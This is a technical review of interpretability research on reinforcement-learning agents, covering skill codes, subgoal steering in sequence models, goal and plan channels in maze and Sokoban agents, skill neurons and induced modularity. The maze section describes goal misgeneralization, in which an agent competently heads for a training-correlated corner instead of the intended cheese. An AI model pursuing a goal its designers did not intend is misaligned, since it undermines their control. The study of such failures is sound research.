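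The strongest recent results in games come from Wayfarer, an agent that Lintunen and Machado (2026), in *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options*, tested on ten Atari games that are hard to explore or have long-delayed rewards. It outperformed all earlier agents that learn from a single stream of experience. Wayfarer first learns features that change slowly as the agent moves around. In a world with two rooms, such a feature might be low in one room and high in the other. For each feature u, the agent learns two options, with the rewards

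r⁺ = u(later observation) − u(current observation),  r⁻ = −r⁺

The option that raises the example feature would take the agent through the doorway, and the other would bring it back. Each option stops with a fixed probability at every step, so training can't shorten the options on average.

All of Wayfarer's options share one convolutional encoder, and each has its own output head. A separate main network chooses between options and single actions, and it also learns from the experience the options produce. The agent seems to use options mainly at the edge of what it has explored and to return to single actions as an area becomes familiar. A route that began as an option can therefore end up in the main network's weights, where it has no label, and deleting the option would then probably not remove the behavior.

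### A label is not a location

A skill code is an input to the network, and the layers that process it may be entirely shared between skills. A robot that hops with code 3 and flips with code 7 therefore doesn't necessarily have separate places in its network for hopping and flipping.

DIAYN simply appends z to the observation. As *Stochastic Neural Networks for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2017) points out, this has the same effect as changing the biases of the first hidden layer, which computes

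h = f(W_s s + W_z z + b)

If z is a list of zeros with a single 1 in position k, then W_z z is the k-th column of W_z. Each skill therefore has its own biases in the first layer and shares all the other weights. DIAYN's networks have 300 hidden units, so each skill has 300 biases of its own.

A robot on a line shows how little this reveals about the neurons. Say it has two skills, going to position 2 and going to position 6. The code sets a target g to 2 or 6 through the biases of two neurons, and x is the robot's current position:

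h₁ = ReLU(x − g),  h₂ = ReLU(g − x),  velocity = h₂ − h₁

The neurons correspond to directions of movement, h₁ to left and h₂ to right, and the skills differ only in their target. From x = 0 both skills use h₂, and from x = 8 both use h₁. Removing h₂ leaves the robot unable to move right under either skill. At x = 4, the first skill activates only h₁ and the second activates only h₂, so an experimenter who recorded the network only at this position would wrongly conclude that each skill has its own neuron.

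Designers can make more of the network specific to each skill. *Stochastic Neural Networks for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* also describes a version in which the code changes all the first-layer weights, not just the biases. But more separation can make training harder. In *MaestroMotif* (2024), a single network that received the skill's index as an input learned its skills well, but performance collapsed when each skill had its own output head. The researchers attribute the collapse to interference between the skills' weight updates, noting that the agent used one skill almost 50 times as often as another. Skills can only interfere this way in weights they share, so the separate heads had not made them independent.

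The overlap between two behaviors in a network can also vary with depth. *Deep neuroethology of a virtual rodent* (2019) trained a simulated rat on several tasks and compared its neural activity during behaviors that occurred in more than one, such as running. The activity was partly similar across tasks in the layers closest to the muscles, but largely different in the network's core, further from the output. Similar activity doesn't prove that the same neurons cause the behavior, but these results fit a network that reuses movements across tasks and represents the task separately.

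For a language model, the label can be a written description of the skill in the model's context. *PR-OPD* (2026) examined such agents using two models. A probe on the middle layers distinguished a skill description from unrelated text or no text with more than 88 percent accuracy. It was less accurate at distinguishing the right skill from one that belonged to a different attempt, at 65.4 percent for the larger model and 79.4 percent for the smaller. But the description changed activations throughout the network, so a probe in one layer can identify a skill whose effects are spread over all layers.

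A skill can have a known location in a network if engineers define it as a set of the network's parts. Shen and Henderson (2026), in *Temporally Extended Mixture-of-Experts Models*, did this with gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and activates only a few for each token. Each layer of gpt-oss-20b activates 4 of its 32 experts, and the selection normally changes at about 95 percent of tokens. Shen and Henderson defined an option as the set of experts that a layer may use, and trained a controller in each layer to change the set only when the gain outweighed a deliberation cost. With larger sets, which need changing less often, the share of tokens at which the set changed fell from over 50 percent to below 5 percent, while the model kept up to 90 percent of its accuracy on tests of math and general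 knowledge.

One can point to an option of this kind exactly. But the purpose was to save memory, and the sets needn't match any skill that a person would name. Each layer also switches independently, so the model as a whole has no single current option. (Penalties during training, a different approach, can lead a network to form modules by itself.)

### Subgoals in a model trained to predict actions

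In all these systems, the researchers gave the network a place for its skill labels. In *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2025), Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues at Google asked whether a network forms skills internally without one. They trained sequence models on recordings of expert agents to predict the expert's next action and, as a secondary objective, its next observation. The recordings contained no rewards or information about the expert's goals.

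The experts had to visit colored cells in a particular order, and stepping on the wrong color ended the attempt. One environment was a 7-by-7 grid with four walls and eight colors. The colors came in four fixed pairs, and each pair was one subgoal. In the other environment, the agent was a simulated four-legged robot, again called the ant, which moved across a floor with four colors by applying forces to its eight joints.

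Probes could partly decode the expert's current subgoal from the residual stream. In the grid model, accuracy was about 30 percent in the early layers, barely above the 25 percent expected from guessing among four subgoals. It rose to about 50 percent near the middle and stayed high in later layers, except in models with long training, where it dropped again near the output. The probes also became more confident as the expert's movements revealed where it was going, so some errors probably occurred when the subgoal was still unclear.

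To find out whether they could also set the subgoal, Kobayashi and colleagues froze the model and trained one matrix U for each subgoal. At a chosen layer, they changed the residual stream e at every step:

e ← e + Ue

Here the added vector depends on e, so the change can adapt to the agent's position and surroundings, whereas ordinary steering adds the same vector in every situation. In the grid model, e had 256 entries and U had rank 16, so U could change e only within a 16-dimensional subspace.

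The test tasks were longer than any in the training data and put the subgoals in new orders. In the grid, the models had trained on tasks with three subgoals and were tested on one with six. When the researchers switched the controllers on in the right order, the models completed these tasks at a high success rate without retraining.

The controllers worked best near the middle of the network, but the subgoal remained readable well beyond it. Kobayashi and colleagues' explanation is that turning a subgoal into a specific movement takes several layers, and a change close to the output leaves too few of them.

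The probes test readability, and the controllers test the weaker form of sufficiency, in which the rest of the network stays in place. Neither shows that any part of the network is used for only one subgoal. All the controllers act on the same residual stream at the same depth, and the subspaces they use may overlap.

### Finding the boundaries without labels

The first controllers depended on the researchers knowing the correct subgoal at every step. To remove that requirement, Kobayashi and colleagues trained a *metacontroller*, a network that generates the matrices itself. During training, it sees the whole recorded sequence, including the future, and proposes a short code z̃ at every step. A gate β, between 0 and 1, determines how much of the proposal to use:

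z_t = β_t z̃_t + (1 − β_t) z_{t−1}

A decoder then turns z_t into the matrix U_t. If an entry of the old code is 0.2 and its proposed value is 1.0, a gate value of 0.05 changes the entry to 0.24, and a gate value of 1 changes it to 1.0. The gate works like an option's stopping rule, and the code determines which policy the model follows until the code is replaced.

The training objective is to minimize

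−log p(actions | observations, codes) + α · KL

The KL term penalizes the distribution of proposed codes for diverging from a fixed normal distribution, which limits how much information about the future the codes can carry. Without it, the metacontroller could look ahead and pass on the right action at every step, so it would not need longer skills.

The gate learned to stay near 0 for long stretches and jump to nearly 1 when the expert changed subgoals, even though the objective didn't explicitly reward rare switching. Its jumps matched the true subgoal boundaries almost perfectly, even for the ant, whose observations and movements are continuous.

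The codes were less reliable than the timing. The researchers collected codes that had been active when the ant reached a certain color, then inserted them in new situations at arbitrary moments. The ant reached the intended color 36 percent of the time, compared with 23 percent without the code. For a sequence of two colors that never occurred in training, the rate rose from 10 to 24 percent. Kobayashi and colleagues consider this significant because the codes came from noisy random draws in other layouts. Still, inserting a code made the ant more likely to reach a subgoal but did not reliably get it there.

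Freezing the base model was essential. Training it together with the metacontroller usually led the gate to open once at the very beginning and never again, so a single code covered the whole task. This resembles option-critic's collapse into one option. The collapse happened even for the ant, where the base model started from its pretrained weights. Joint training used the same objective and architecture as training with a frozen base model, which suggests that the boundaries came from what the frozen model had already learned about subgoals. A base model that is still training can also reduce the loss by changing its own weights, so the switches are no longer necessary.

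### Reinforcement learning on the codes

Kobayashi and colleagues then used the codes to learn tasks that standard reinforcement learning could not. The agent received a reward of 1 for completing the entire sequence of subgoals and nothing otherwise. When the pretrained model sampled actions from its own predictions, it succeeded about once in a million attempts, so standard reinforcement learning had almost no successes to learn from.

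In *internal RL*, a new policy reads the residual stream and chooses a code, which stays active until the trained gate signals a switch. Everything else, including the base model, stays fixed and acts as part of the environment. The search becomes far smaller. In the grid task, an agent that picked one of the four subgoals at random six times and carried out each perfectly would succeed, on average, once in 4⁶ = 4,096 attempts.

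Internal RL reached a high success rate in both environments, though the ant's rate is relative to an expert that succeeded only 70 percent of the time. None of the alternatives, including an earlier hierarchical method and a metacontroller trained together with its base model, learned the tasks within a million episodes. A version that changed its code at every step succeeded fairly often at first but failed to improve. Good random exploration was evidently not enough, and holding a code for many steps also helped the agent learn which choices had led to the reward.

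These results all come from two synthetic environments with a built-in hierarchy. Every task is a sequence of subgoals from a short list, and the experts do little except pursue them one after another. Kobayashi and colleagues advise caution about the size of the advantage and call for tests on larger models. Language models do seem to need control that changes over time. According to *Internalizing LLM Reasoning via Discovery and Replay of Latent Actions* (2026), a single steering vector doesn't suit multi-step reasoning because the best direction differs from one phase to the next. But this doesn't show that the boundaries between phases are as clear as those between colored cells.

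The base models also learned by imitating experts that already had subgoals. An agent that has to find its own way to a reward might organize its network differently, but agents that learned the puzzle game Sokoban through reinforcement learning also formed internal plans.

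## Goals and plans in the channels of game-playing agents

Two game-playing agents provide some of the most detailed evidence of what reinforcement learning produces inside a network. One navigates mazes, and several of its channels encode the position of its goal. The other solves Sokoban puzzles, and its channels encode the moves it is about to make.

### A maze agent with two goals

The maze agent is a mouse looking for cheese. Langosco and colleagues trained it in their research on *goal misgeneralization*, in which an agent stays competent in new situations but pursues a goal its designers didn't intend. During training, the cheese was always in the 5-by-5 block of squares in the maze's top-right corner, so going to the cheese and going to the corner earned similar rewards. When the cheese is elsewhere, the agent sometimes goes to the cheese and sometimes heads for the corner instead.

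In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, an early attempt to find such goals inside a network, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) first tried to predict the agent's choice in about 5,000 mazes with a decision square, where the paths to the cheese and the corner separate. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4 percent of them. A simple classifier using three distances, such as the number of steps to the cheese, predicted the outcome with 82.4 percent accuracy. The straight-line distance to the cheese doesn't affect the best route, but it improved the prediction even after accounting for walking distance, so the agent seems to go for cheese that looks close.

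### Eleven channels that track the cheese

The network has 3.5 million weights and 15 convolutional layers. About halfway through, it has 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid, for a total of 32,768 activations. Mini and colleagues looked at these grids for mazes with the cheese in different places and found 11 channels with high values near the cheese.

They then used activation patching to test whether the agent relies on these channels. In 200 mazes, they replaced the 11 channels' activations with those from another maze. The agent's most likely action at the decision square changed in 40 percent of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11 percent when it was in the same place. So the channels affect behavior mainly through the cheese's position, but they also carry some other information about the maze.

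A second test gave a weaker result. Here Mini and colleagues averaged the change in action probabilities over all open squares of 30 mazes and added a control with 11 random channels:

| Patched channels | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| 11 cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 random channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

The changes are small partly because the agent has no real choice between the cheese and the corner on most squares. But even for the cheese-tracking channels, about two-thirds of the effect remained when the cheese had not moved. The researchers concede that this is weaker than one would expect if the channels encoded only the cheese's position. They suggest they may have picked channels with unusually large effects of every kind.

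When the researchers set a single activation in channel 55 to +5.5, the agent often went to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. This didn't work for every location, and it worked less well far from the route to the top-right corner.

To compare ways of redirecting the agent, they removed the cheese and scored each target square by the probabilities p of the actions on the direct path to it:

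score = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_t)^(1/t)

On 13-by-13 mazes, the average score was 0.647 when the researchers edited channel 55 alone and 0.695 when they edited all 11 channels. Because the score compounds with each step, this difference raises the chance of walking straight to the target on a ten-step path from 1.3 percent to 2.6 percent. Placing real cheese on the target square worked better than either edit, so the network must have other ways of tracking the cheese that the researchers had not found.

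They found no channels for the agent's other goal, reaching the top-right corner, which is the goal a safety researcher would most want to remove. But they computed a steering vector for it by subtracting the activations in an ordinary maze from those in the same maze with an open path to the extreme top right. Adding this vector made the agent more likely to head for the corner, but subtracting it didn't make the agent less likely to. By contrast, subtracting a "cheese vector" made the agent largely ignore the cheese, but adding it had no effect.

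### Path channels in Sokoban

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto target squares. Boxes can't be pulled, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable, and a good player has to plan. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) studies a network that learned the game purely from reward, without being given a model of the rules or a search procedure. Its three recurrent convolutional layers keep information from one move to the next, and the network runs through all three layers three times before each move.

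In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Bush and colleagues had already found plans in this type of network. They trained probes that predicted the agent's future moves from its activations, and showed that these plans affected its behavior. They also suggested that the network searches forward from the boxes and backward from the targets at the same time.

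Taufeeque and colleagues found that individual channels contain the plan, so the probes weren't necessary. They call these channels *path channels*. Each of the simplest ones represents a direction of movement and is active on the squares from which a box or the agent will move that way. If the plan is to push a box down twice and then right twice, the "down" channels are active on the box's square and the one below it, and the "right" channels on the next two squares of its path.

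The three layers have 96 such channels in all. The researchers inspected each one and classified 59 as path channels: 20 for box movements, 10 for agent movements and 29 that combine several directions. Of the other 37, eight extract the agent's next action from the plan and eight mainly mark targets. The researchers could not interpret the remaining 21.

### What removing the path channels does

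To test this classification, Taufeeque and colleagues erased what a set of channels had stored from the previous step and let the network recompute them from the current observation. These channels could still respond to the board but could no longer carry a plan from one step to the next.

| Channels without memory | Drop in the share of levels solved |
|---|---|
| All 59 path channels | 57.6% |
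| 37 random path channels | 41.3% |
| The 37 other channels | 10.5% |

These drops are relative to the intact network. The second row rules out the explanation that path channels matter more only because there are more of them. But the test erases only the channels' memory, so it is not a full ablation. The network recomputes the next-action channels at every step, so erasing their memory should do little damage even though the agent can't act without them.

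The researchers therefore also edited channels to make the agent take a different action from the one it was about to take, and counted how often this worked over 10,000 moves:

| What they edited | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Next-action channels (pooled over the whole grid) | 99.7% |
| Next-action channels (at the agent's square) | 98.9% |
| Box- and agent-movement channels together | 88.1% |
| Box-movement channels | 86.3% |
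| Agent-movement channels | 53.2% |
| Directions from a box-movement probe | 82.5% |
| Directions from an agent-movement probe | 20.7% |

The agent-movement channels score lower because they matter only when the agent isn't pushing a box, and the test also included moves that push a box. The probes did worse than the channels, especially for agent movements. Taufeeque and colleagues attribute this to the probes also giving weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan.

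Some of the 21 uninterpreted channels probably carry parts of the plan too. The researchers tried to predict each channel's activations from the objects on the board and the agent's future moves. The correlation between predicted and actual activations was 66.4 percent for box-movement channels, 48.0 percent for combined channels and 40.2 percent for the uninterpreted ones. When they used only the objects, the correlation was below 20 percent for every channel.

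### How the network builds a plan

The network's weights also show how the plan forms. Some kernels (a convolutional layer's small sets of weights) respond to boxes and targets and activate path channels next to them, which starts fragments of a path. *Plan extension kernels* then lengthen these fragments one square at a time. When a "right" channel is active on one square, these kernels activate it on the next square to the right, which extends a path forward from a box. Others extend a path backward from a target. The kernels for continuing straight have larger weights than those for turning, so the plan usually turns only when it can't continue straight.

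Walls produce negative activations. The kernels that extend a path also carry these negative values back along it, erasing its last few steps so that another path can take over. In one level, the plan reached a wall, shrank back to an earlier junction and grew again in a different direction. When the researchers forced the activations there to be positive, the network planned a route through the wall.

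When two plans compete for the same box, the channels for different directions suppress each other on each square until only the stronger one stays active. The researchers built a level with two equally good routes, one going right then down and the other going down then right. Normally one route soon disappeared, but when they zeroed the kernels between the two directions' channels, both stayed active.

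This procedure usually finds the shorter path, but only because shorter paths take less time to complete. Taufeeque and colleagues started the network with two partial plans, one for a path of 13 squares and one for a path of 7, each two squares short of completion. The network chose the longer path. The agent had lost 0.1 reward for every step during training, yet its path channels did not represent length as a penalty. This small difference between the training reward and what the network computes would rarely show in behavior on ordinary levels.

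The researchers also used the kernels to edit the agent. It had trained on 10-by-10 boards, and on a 40-by-40 board its plans faded after 10 to 15 squares. Multiplying the kernels that update the hidden state by 1.2 allowed it to solve such a level. (The paper's main text gives the factor as 1.4, but its appendix reports success at 1.2 and shows the plan stuck in a loop at 1.4.)

A simplified calculation shows why the factor matters. Suppose each new square of a path receives 0.8 times the activation of the square before it. After ten squares, 11 percent of the signal is left (0.8¹⁰). Multiplying the weight by 1.2 gives 0.96, which leaves 66 percent. Multiplying it by 1.4 gives 1.12, so the signal triples and may become too strong for negative values to erase. The real network limits the size of its activations, but it had a similar problem. One plan could not backtrack, and activations elsewhere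 were chaotic.

The successful edit scaled the hidden-state kernels of all channels. Scaling only those of the path channels worked less well, although knowing that the plan was stored there helped the researchers diagnose the problem.

### Several copies, with different uses

Both networks concentrate a specific piece of information in a few channels, each carrying a version of it. The maze agent has 11 channels for the position of the cheese. The Sokoban agent has three channels for pushing a box up, five for left, and six each for down and right.

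The Sokoban copies serve partly different purposes. Some hold moves up to about 10 steps ahead, and others hold moves 10 to 50 steps ahead. If one box has to cross a square to the right and another has to cross it downward later, a short-term channel holds the first push while a long-term channel holds the second. Copies in different layers also speed up planning, because each convolution can extend a path by only one square. In the test above, erasing 63 percent of the path channels caused 72 percent of the damage that came from erasing all of them. The 22 path channels that kept their memory should have compensated for most of the loss if the copies were interchangeable.

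Training seems to produce this arrangement reliably. In four more Sokoban networks with different random starting points, an automatic method found 28 to 36 planning channels, including both short-term and long-term ones in every network. However, even in the original network, the method missed or mislabeled some channels that the researchers had identified by hand.

The maze result shows that someone trying to delete a goal could easily miss some of its copies. These channels also hold information that a skill uses, such as the cheese's location, rather than the whole skill, so an agent without that information can still move through mazes.

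### Skill neurons and memory circuits

Other researchers have looked for the parts of an agent that matter for a whole task. Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Neuron-level Balance between Stability and Plasticity in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, wanted to stop agents from forgetting old tasks while learning new ones, such as pressing a button and then opening a window with a simulated robot arm. They looked for "RL skill neurons," whose activity goes with success:

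agreement = share of steps on which the neuron and the agent's success are both above average or both not

score = max(agreement, 1 − agreement)

The second line also gives a high score to neurons that are reliably less active when the agent succeeds. The method then slows learning in the neurons with the highest scores by multiplying their weight updates by 0.2 × (1 − score). For a neuron with a score of 0.9, updates shrink to 2 percent of their normal size.

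On the button and window tasks, the success rate on earlier tasks fell by 50 points when agents only rehearsed old experience. It fell by 8 points when the method also protected the chosen neurons, and by 70 when it protected random ones instead. Protecting random neurons may therefore be worse than protecting none, although each result comes from only three training runs.

This is good evidence that the score picks out neurons worth preserving, but weaker evidence that the skill is located in them. The method worked best when it protected 20 percent of all neurons, which is a large share for a single skill. The score is also a kind of probe, so a neuron that merely detects an open drawer would score well on opening drawers even if it played no part in opening them. Lan and colleagues tested the neurons by protecting them, which doesn't show what the agent would lose without them.

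*Reverse-Engineering Memory in DreamerV3* (Sobotka, 2025) found that a much smaller share of the network was enough in DreamerV3, an agent that learns to predict its environment and trains on its own predictions. Subnetworks with as little as 0.16 percent of the agent's parameters kept its full performance on tasks that depend on memory. Sobotka could change the agent's behavior by editing these subnetworks, with an average success rate of 90 percent.

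These circuits can do the task on their own, a strict test of sufficiency that few sets of parts in language models pass. But the search for a subnetwork may create part of the skill it finds. Switching off all weights outside the same circuits also improved agents that had not finished training. Choosing which weights to keep can therefore improve performance by itself, and a subnetwork that can do the task is not necessarily the one the full network used.

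### One behavior, possibly two computations

All these methods look for the location of whatever a single label describes, such as "going to the cheese," but that label may cover more than one computation. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Agents with Susceptibilities*, studied a simpler mouse on an open 11-by-11 grid. The cheese was in the top-left corner in 40 percent of training episodes and could be anywhere in the rest. The agent learned in three stages. It first moved up or left at random, then went straight to the corner, and finally went to the cheese wherever it was.

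The researchers measured how much each layer contributes to the agent's behavior from different starting positions. They first estimated a layer's effective complexity, λ, from the agent's regret, which is the reward it misses compared with the best possible policy:

λ ≈ nβ × (average regret of similar networks − regret of the trained network)

The similar networks differ from the trained one only in that layer's weights, and nβ is a constant that controls how far they can differ. If small changes to a layer greatly reduce reward, the layer has a high λ. The layer's *susceptibility* to a starting position is the rate at which λ changes as that position becomes more common in training.

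In the first stage, when the agent ignored the image, nearly all the complexity was in the last two layers. Once the agent started using the image, the convolutional layers accounted for most of it. At the start of the third stage, the starting positions split into two groups. In the first group, the agent started to the right of the cheese, below it, or both, so its older habit of going to the corner already took it past the cheese. In the second, the agent had needed to learn something new. Elliott and colleagues suggest that the network kept a simple routine for the first group and added a more complex one for the second, although the agent's behavior looked the same in both.

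Steering gave some independent support. In agents trained from the start with the cheese anywhere, the researchers recorded activations with the cheese on one side of the mouse and then on the opposite side, and added the difference until the agent no longer headed for the cheese. About 79 percent of these agents also treated one or two directions differently, and which ones varied with the random starting point. In the last layer before the output layer, these directions were harder to steer away from in 76 percent of the networks tested, compared with only 37 percent in the first convolutional block.

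The two measures did not always agree. As training continued, the two groups of positions merged, which suggests that the network was simplifying a policy it had already learned. But in agents trained with the cheese in the corner half the time, the difference in resistance to steering grew over the same period. This difference also appeared in agents where susceptibilities showed no special directions. The two routines therefore remain a hypothesis. If it is right, a researcher who located "going to the cheese" from one set of starting positions could miss part of what the agent uses from another.

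### Does convolution make the channels readable?

The maze and Sokoban networks may be unusually easy to interpret because both are convolutional and both games take place on a grid. Each position in a channel corresponds to a position on the board, so the network has to learn only what a channel detects, and the architecture preserves the location. A fully connected layer has no built-in correspondence of this kind and could encode the position of the cheese as a pattern over all its neurons.

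This objection is right about the single activation edited in the maze agent. Channel 55 has 256 activations, one for each part of the maze, so changing one is much like drawing cheese at that spot. The more meaningful figure is 11 channels out of 128.

But convolution doesn't explain why so few channels are involved. The network could have represented "cheese here" as a mixture of all 128 channels at each position. The Sokoban network mixes channels this way in its first two layers, which are convolutional but have no nonlinear function between or after them. Individual channels there have no special meaning, and Taufeeque and colleagues had to multiply the kernels together to interpret them. The readable channels are in the later layers, where nonlinear functions act on each channel separately. Neurons and the residual stream in transformers differ in the same way, so the nonlinearity probably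 matters as well as the grid.

There is less evidence from other architectures. Zhang's *What Do World Models Learn in RL?* examined two networks that simulate the Atari games Breakout and Pong, one of them a transformer. Linear probes could read the positions of objects from both, and more flexible probes did only slightly better. However, these networks predict the game rather than play it, and a linear probe finds a direction rather than a unit. The subgoals that Kobayashi and colleagues controlled in their sequence models also lay in subspaces of the residual stream. Goals and plans can therefore be accessible without convolution, but the evidence that one can read them from individual units comes mainly from convolutional agents on small grids.

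## Modules: groups of units with their own function

Even if single units don't correspond to skills, groups of units, or modules, might. *Structural* modularity depends on how the group is connected to the rest of the network, and *functional* modularity on whether the group has one job that the rest of the network doesn't do. A group can have either kind without the other. For example, two halves of a network could have no connections between them and still compute the same thing, and a group with one clear job could exchange signals with every other part.

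### Scoring structure

The usual measure of structural modularity is the score Q:

Q = Σ [w_c / m − (d_c / 2m)²]

The sum runs over the groups. A connection's strength is the absolute value of its weight. Here m is the total strength of all connections, w_c is the total strength of those inside group c, and d_c is the sum, over the units in group c, of the strengths of each unit's connections. The first term is the share of connection strength that lies inside the group, and the second is the share expected if the units connected at random.

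Take eight neurons in two layers of four, where every neuron in the first layer connects to every neuron in the second. Split them into a left half and a right half, each with two neurons from each layer. Four connections lie inside each half and eight cross between the halves. If the inside connections have strength 0.9 and the crossing ones 0.1, then m = 8, w_c = 3.6 and d_c = 8 for each half, so

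Q = 2 × [3.6/8 − (8/16)²] = 2 × (0.45 − 0.25) = 0.4

If all 16 connections have strength 0.5, Q is 0.

### Clusters in ordinary networks

Most training methods don't encourage modules, but modules might form anyway. *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (Filan, Casper and colleagues, 2021) looked for them in image classifiers using a related score, the normalized cut. For each group, this score divides the strength of the connections leaving the group by d_c, then adds up the results. A low score means the network splits easily into groups. In the example above, the score is 0.8/8 + 0.8/8 = 0.2 for the modular network and 1 for the uniform one.

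Uneven weights can produce some clustering by chance, so Filan and colleagues also shuffled the weights within each layer and compared the trained network with the shuffled versions. Large networks trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, were more clusterable than 99 of 100 shuffled versions. Small fully connected networks were usually more clusterable than their shuffled versions if training had included dropout or the removal of weak weights. Mid-sized convolutional networks mostly were not more clusterable than their shuffled versions.

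The researchers suspected that clusters form when parts of a network compute different things independently. To test this, they trained networks on pairs of digits placed side by side. In one version, the two digits were always the same and the network had to name them. In the other, the digits were unrelated and the network had to give the last digit of their sum, which should favor processing each half separately. Networks trained on sums were more clusterable relative to their shuffled versions, though their normalized cuts were no lower.

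*Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (Hod, Filan and colleagues, 2021) tested whether these structural clusters also had functions. It removed clusters one at a time and compared the damage with that from removing random groups of the same size in the same layer. Unusually many clusters were very important, but the average cluster was not always more important than a random group. The average cluster mattered somewhat more than a random group in one ImageNet network and slightly less in another.

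Neurons in the same cluster also tended to respond to similar visual features. But removing a cluster rarely impaired recognition of some image classes much more than others, and by this measure the clusters were often less specialized than random groups of neurons. If recognizing one class counts as a skill, these networks had modules, but they did not have a separate module for each skill.

### Separate weights for separate functions

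Grouping units may be the wrong approach. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, compare units to wires, which several functions can share even when each function has its own weights. They therefore searched for modules among the weights. Their method freezes a trained network and learns a *weight mask*, a list with a 1 for each weight to keep and a 0 for each weight to remove. In simplified form, training minimizes

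(error on one function) + α × (number of weights kept)

where α sets the balance between accuracy and size. Keeping only the masked weights tests sufficiency, and inverting the mask, which removes exactly those weights, tests necessity and specificity.

Csordás and colleagues asked whether a network uses separate weights for different functions, and whether it reuses the same weights when a task requires one function twice. To test the first, they trained networks to add or multiply two numbers, depending on an extra input. The two operations shared many weights near the input and output but fewer in the hidden layers. When a feedforward network kept only its weights for addition, it tended to add even when the input called for multiplication.

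For the second question, Csordás and colleagues trained networks to compute a + b and c + d, with separate inputs and outputs for the two sums. Removing all the weights needed for the first sum lowered a feedforward network's accuracy on it from 100 to 20 percent, but accuracy on the second sum was still 94 percent. In a recurrent network, accuracy after the removal was 2 percent on the first sum and 100 percent on the second. Evidently, the networks had learned addition separately for each sum. The researchers concluded that whether functions share weights depends more on where their inputs and outputs are than on how similar the functions are. They suggest that reusing one adder is hard to learn because the network would have to route different numbers to it without changing how the numbers are represented.

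A network can use different weights for the same skill in different combinations. In another experiment, networks learned to translate commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of moves. The researchers then trained a mask on a subset of commands in which "jump" appeared only by itself, while other verbs appeared in combinations. The subnetwork left by the mask did much worse on combinations with "jump," although the full network had performed well on them. The full network had apparently been using some weights only for those combinations.

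Masks and clusters also led to different conclusions about image classes. Removing the weights that a network needed for only one class sharply lowered its accuracy on that class and had little effect on the others. Without the weights for airplanes, the network mistook airplanes for birds and ships, which also tend to have blue backgrounds. This is compatible with Hod and colleagues' result, because different classes can depend on the same neurons but on different weights.

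### Training an agent to be modular

In *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*, Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025) changed how agents were trained to make modules more likely. They used three tiny environments. In Go to Key, the agent has to reach the correct one of two keys on a 4-by-4 grid. In Dynamic Obstacles, it has to reach a goal on a grid of the same size while avoiding three moving obstacles. The third environment extends this task to a 3-by-3-by-2 grid. The agent receives the coordinates of the objects relative to itself, and its policy network has two hidden layers of 32 neurons.

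The method gives each neuron a position on a plane, with one row per layer, and makes long connections expensive. Training adds the following cost to the usual objective:

cost = λ Σ log((d − 0.95)|w| + 1)

Here w is the weight of a connection, d is its length, and λ is the strength of the penalty. Neighboring rows are 1 apart, so lengths range from 1 to about 1.41. Before it is multiplied by λ, the penalty on a connection of weight 1 is log 1.05, or about 0.05, if the connection runs straight to the next row, and log 1.46, or about 0.38, if it runs from one end of a row to the other end of the next. The logarithm also makes the penalty on one strong connection smaller than the total penalty on two that are half as strong, which favors networks with few connections.

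A useful connection may be long only because of where its neurons happened to start. The algorithm therefore regularly tries swapping each of the ten most strongly connected neurons in a layer with every other neuron in that layer, and keeps the swap that reduces the penalty most. A neuron keeps its connections when it moves, so a swap changes the penalty but not what the network computes. Late in training, the researchers removed the weakest weights and continued training without the penalty.

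This penalty doesn't specify what any module should do, unlike some training methods, which assign knowledge to chosen parts of a network in advance. The networks still consistently separated the two axes. The inputs for horizontal position ended up near the outputs for left and right, and those for vertical position near the outputs for up and down.

Soligo and colleagues detected the modules automatically, starting with the Louvain algorithm, which moves units between groups to increase Q. Used alone, the algorithm split modules into pieces, partly because Q's random baseline allows any two units to connect, whereas these neurons connect only to adjacent layers. Input neurons, which connect to many others, caused further errors. The researchers therefore left out the input neurons at first, then merged neighboring groups as long as this raised the sum of two scores. The structural score,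 isolation, is the share of a group's connection strength that stays inside it. The functional score is how closely the groups match a second grouping, based on which neurons' activations rise and fall together.

### What happened when the researchers disabled a module

Soligo and colleagues disabled a module by replacing all its parameters with −50 and then recorded the agent's moves over 10,000 episodes. In Go to Key, they did this in one network with a strong penalty (λ = 0.12) and one with a weak penalty (λ = 0.02):

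| Penalty | Disabled module | Up/down moves | Left/right moves | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | None | 51% | 49% | 94% |
| Strong | Up/down | 2% | 98% | 35% |
| Strong | Left/right | 97% | 3% | 39% |
| Weak | None | 50% | 50% | 99% |
| Weak | Up/down | 5% | 95% | 40% |
| Weak | Left/right | 72% | 28% | 16% |

In the network with the strong penalty, disabling the up/down module cut up and down moves from 51.0 to 2.4 percent of all moves. The disabling method probably accounts for part of this drop, because each module includes the outputs for its own actions, and large negative weights leading to an output can suppress that action whatever the module normally computes. The agent's remaining behavior is better evidence that the modules have separate functions. In the obstacle environments, its moves were no more likely to fail after the researchers disabled a module, which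 suggests that the other modules still worked.

Modularity also lowered average returns. At the penalty strengths where modules first appeared, they fell by 11.4 percent in Dynamic Obstacles, 12.5 percent in the three-dimensional version and only 0.8 percent in Go to Key. The 0.8 percent loss occurred at about λ = 0.02, a different penalty strength from the one that produced the 95 percent cut. Separation was weaker at λ = 0.02, and 28 percent of moves still went left or right after the left/right module was disabled.

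As stronger penalties made the modules in the obstacle environments fully independent, the networks relied more on information about the goal and less on information about the obstacles. Training for modularity in this way could therefore produce an agent that is easier to understand but less safe.

The modules also represent directions of movement, not goals. In Go to Key, both modules use information about which key is the target, so deleting one would impair movement along an axis without removing the goal of reaching that key.

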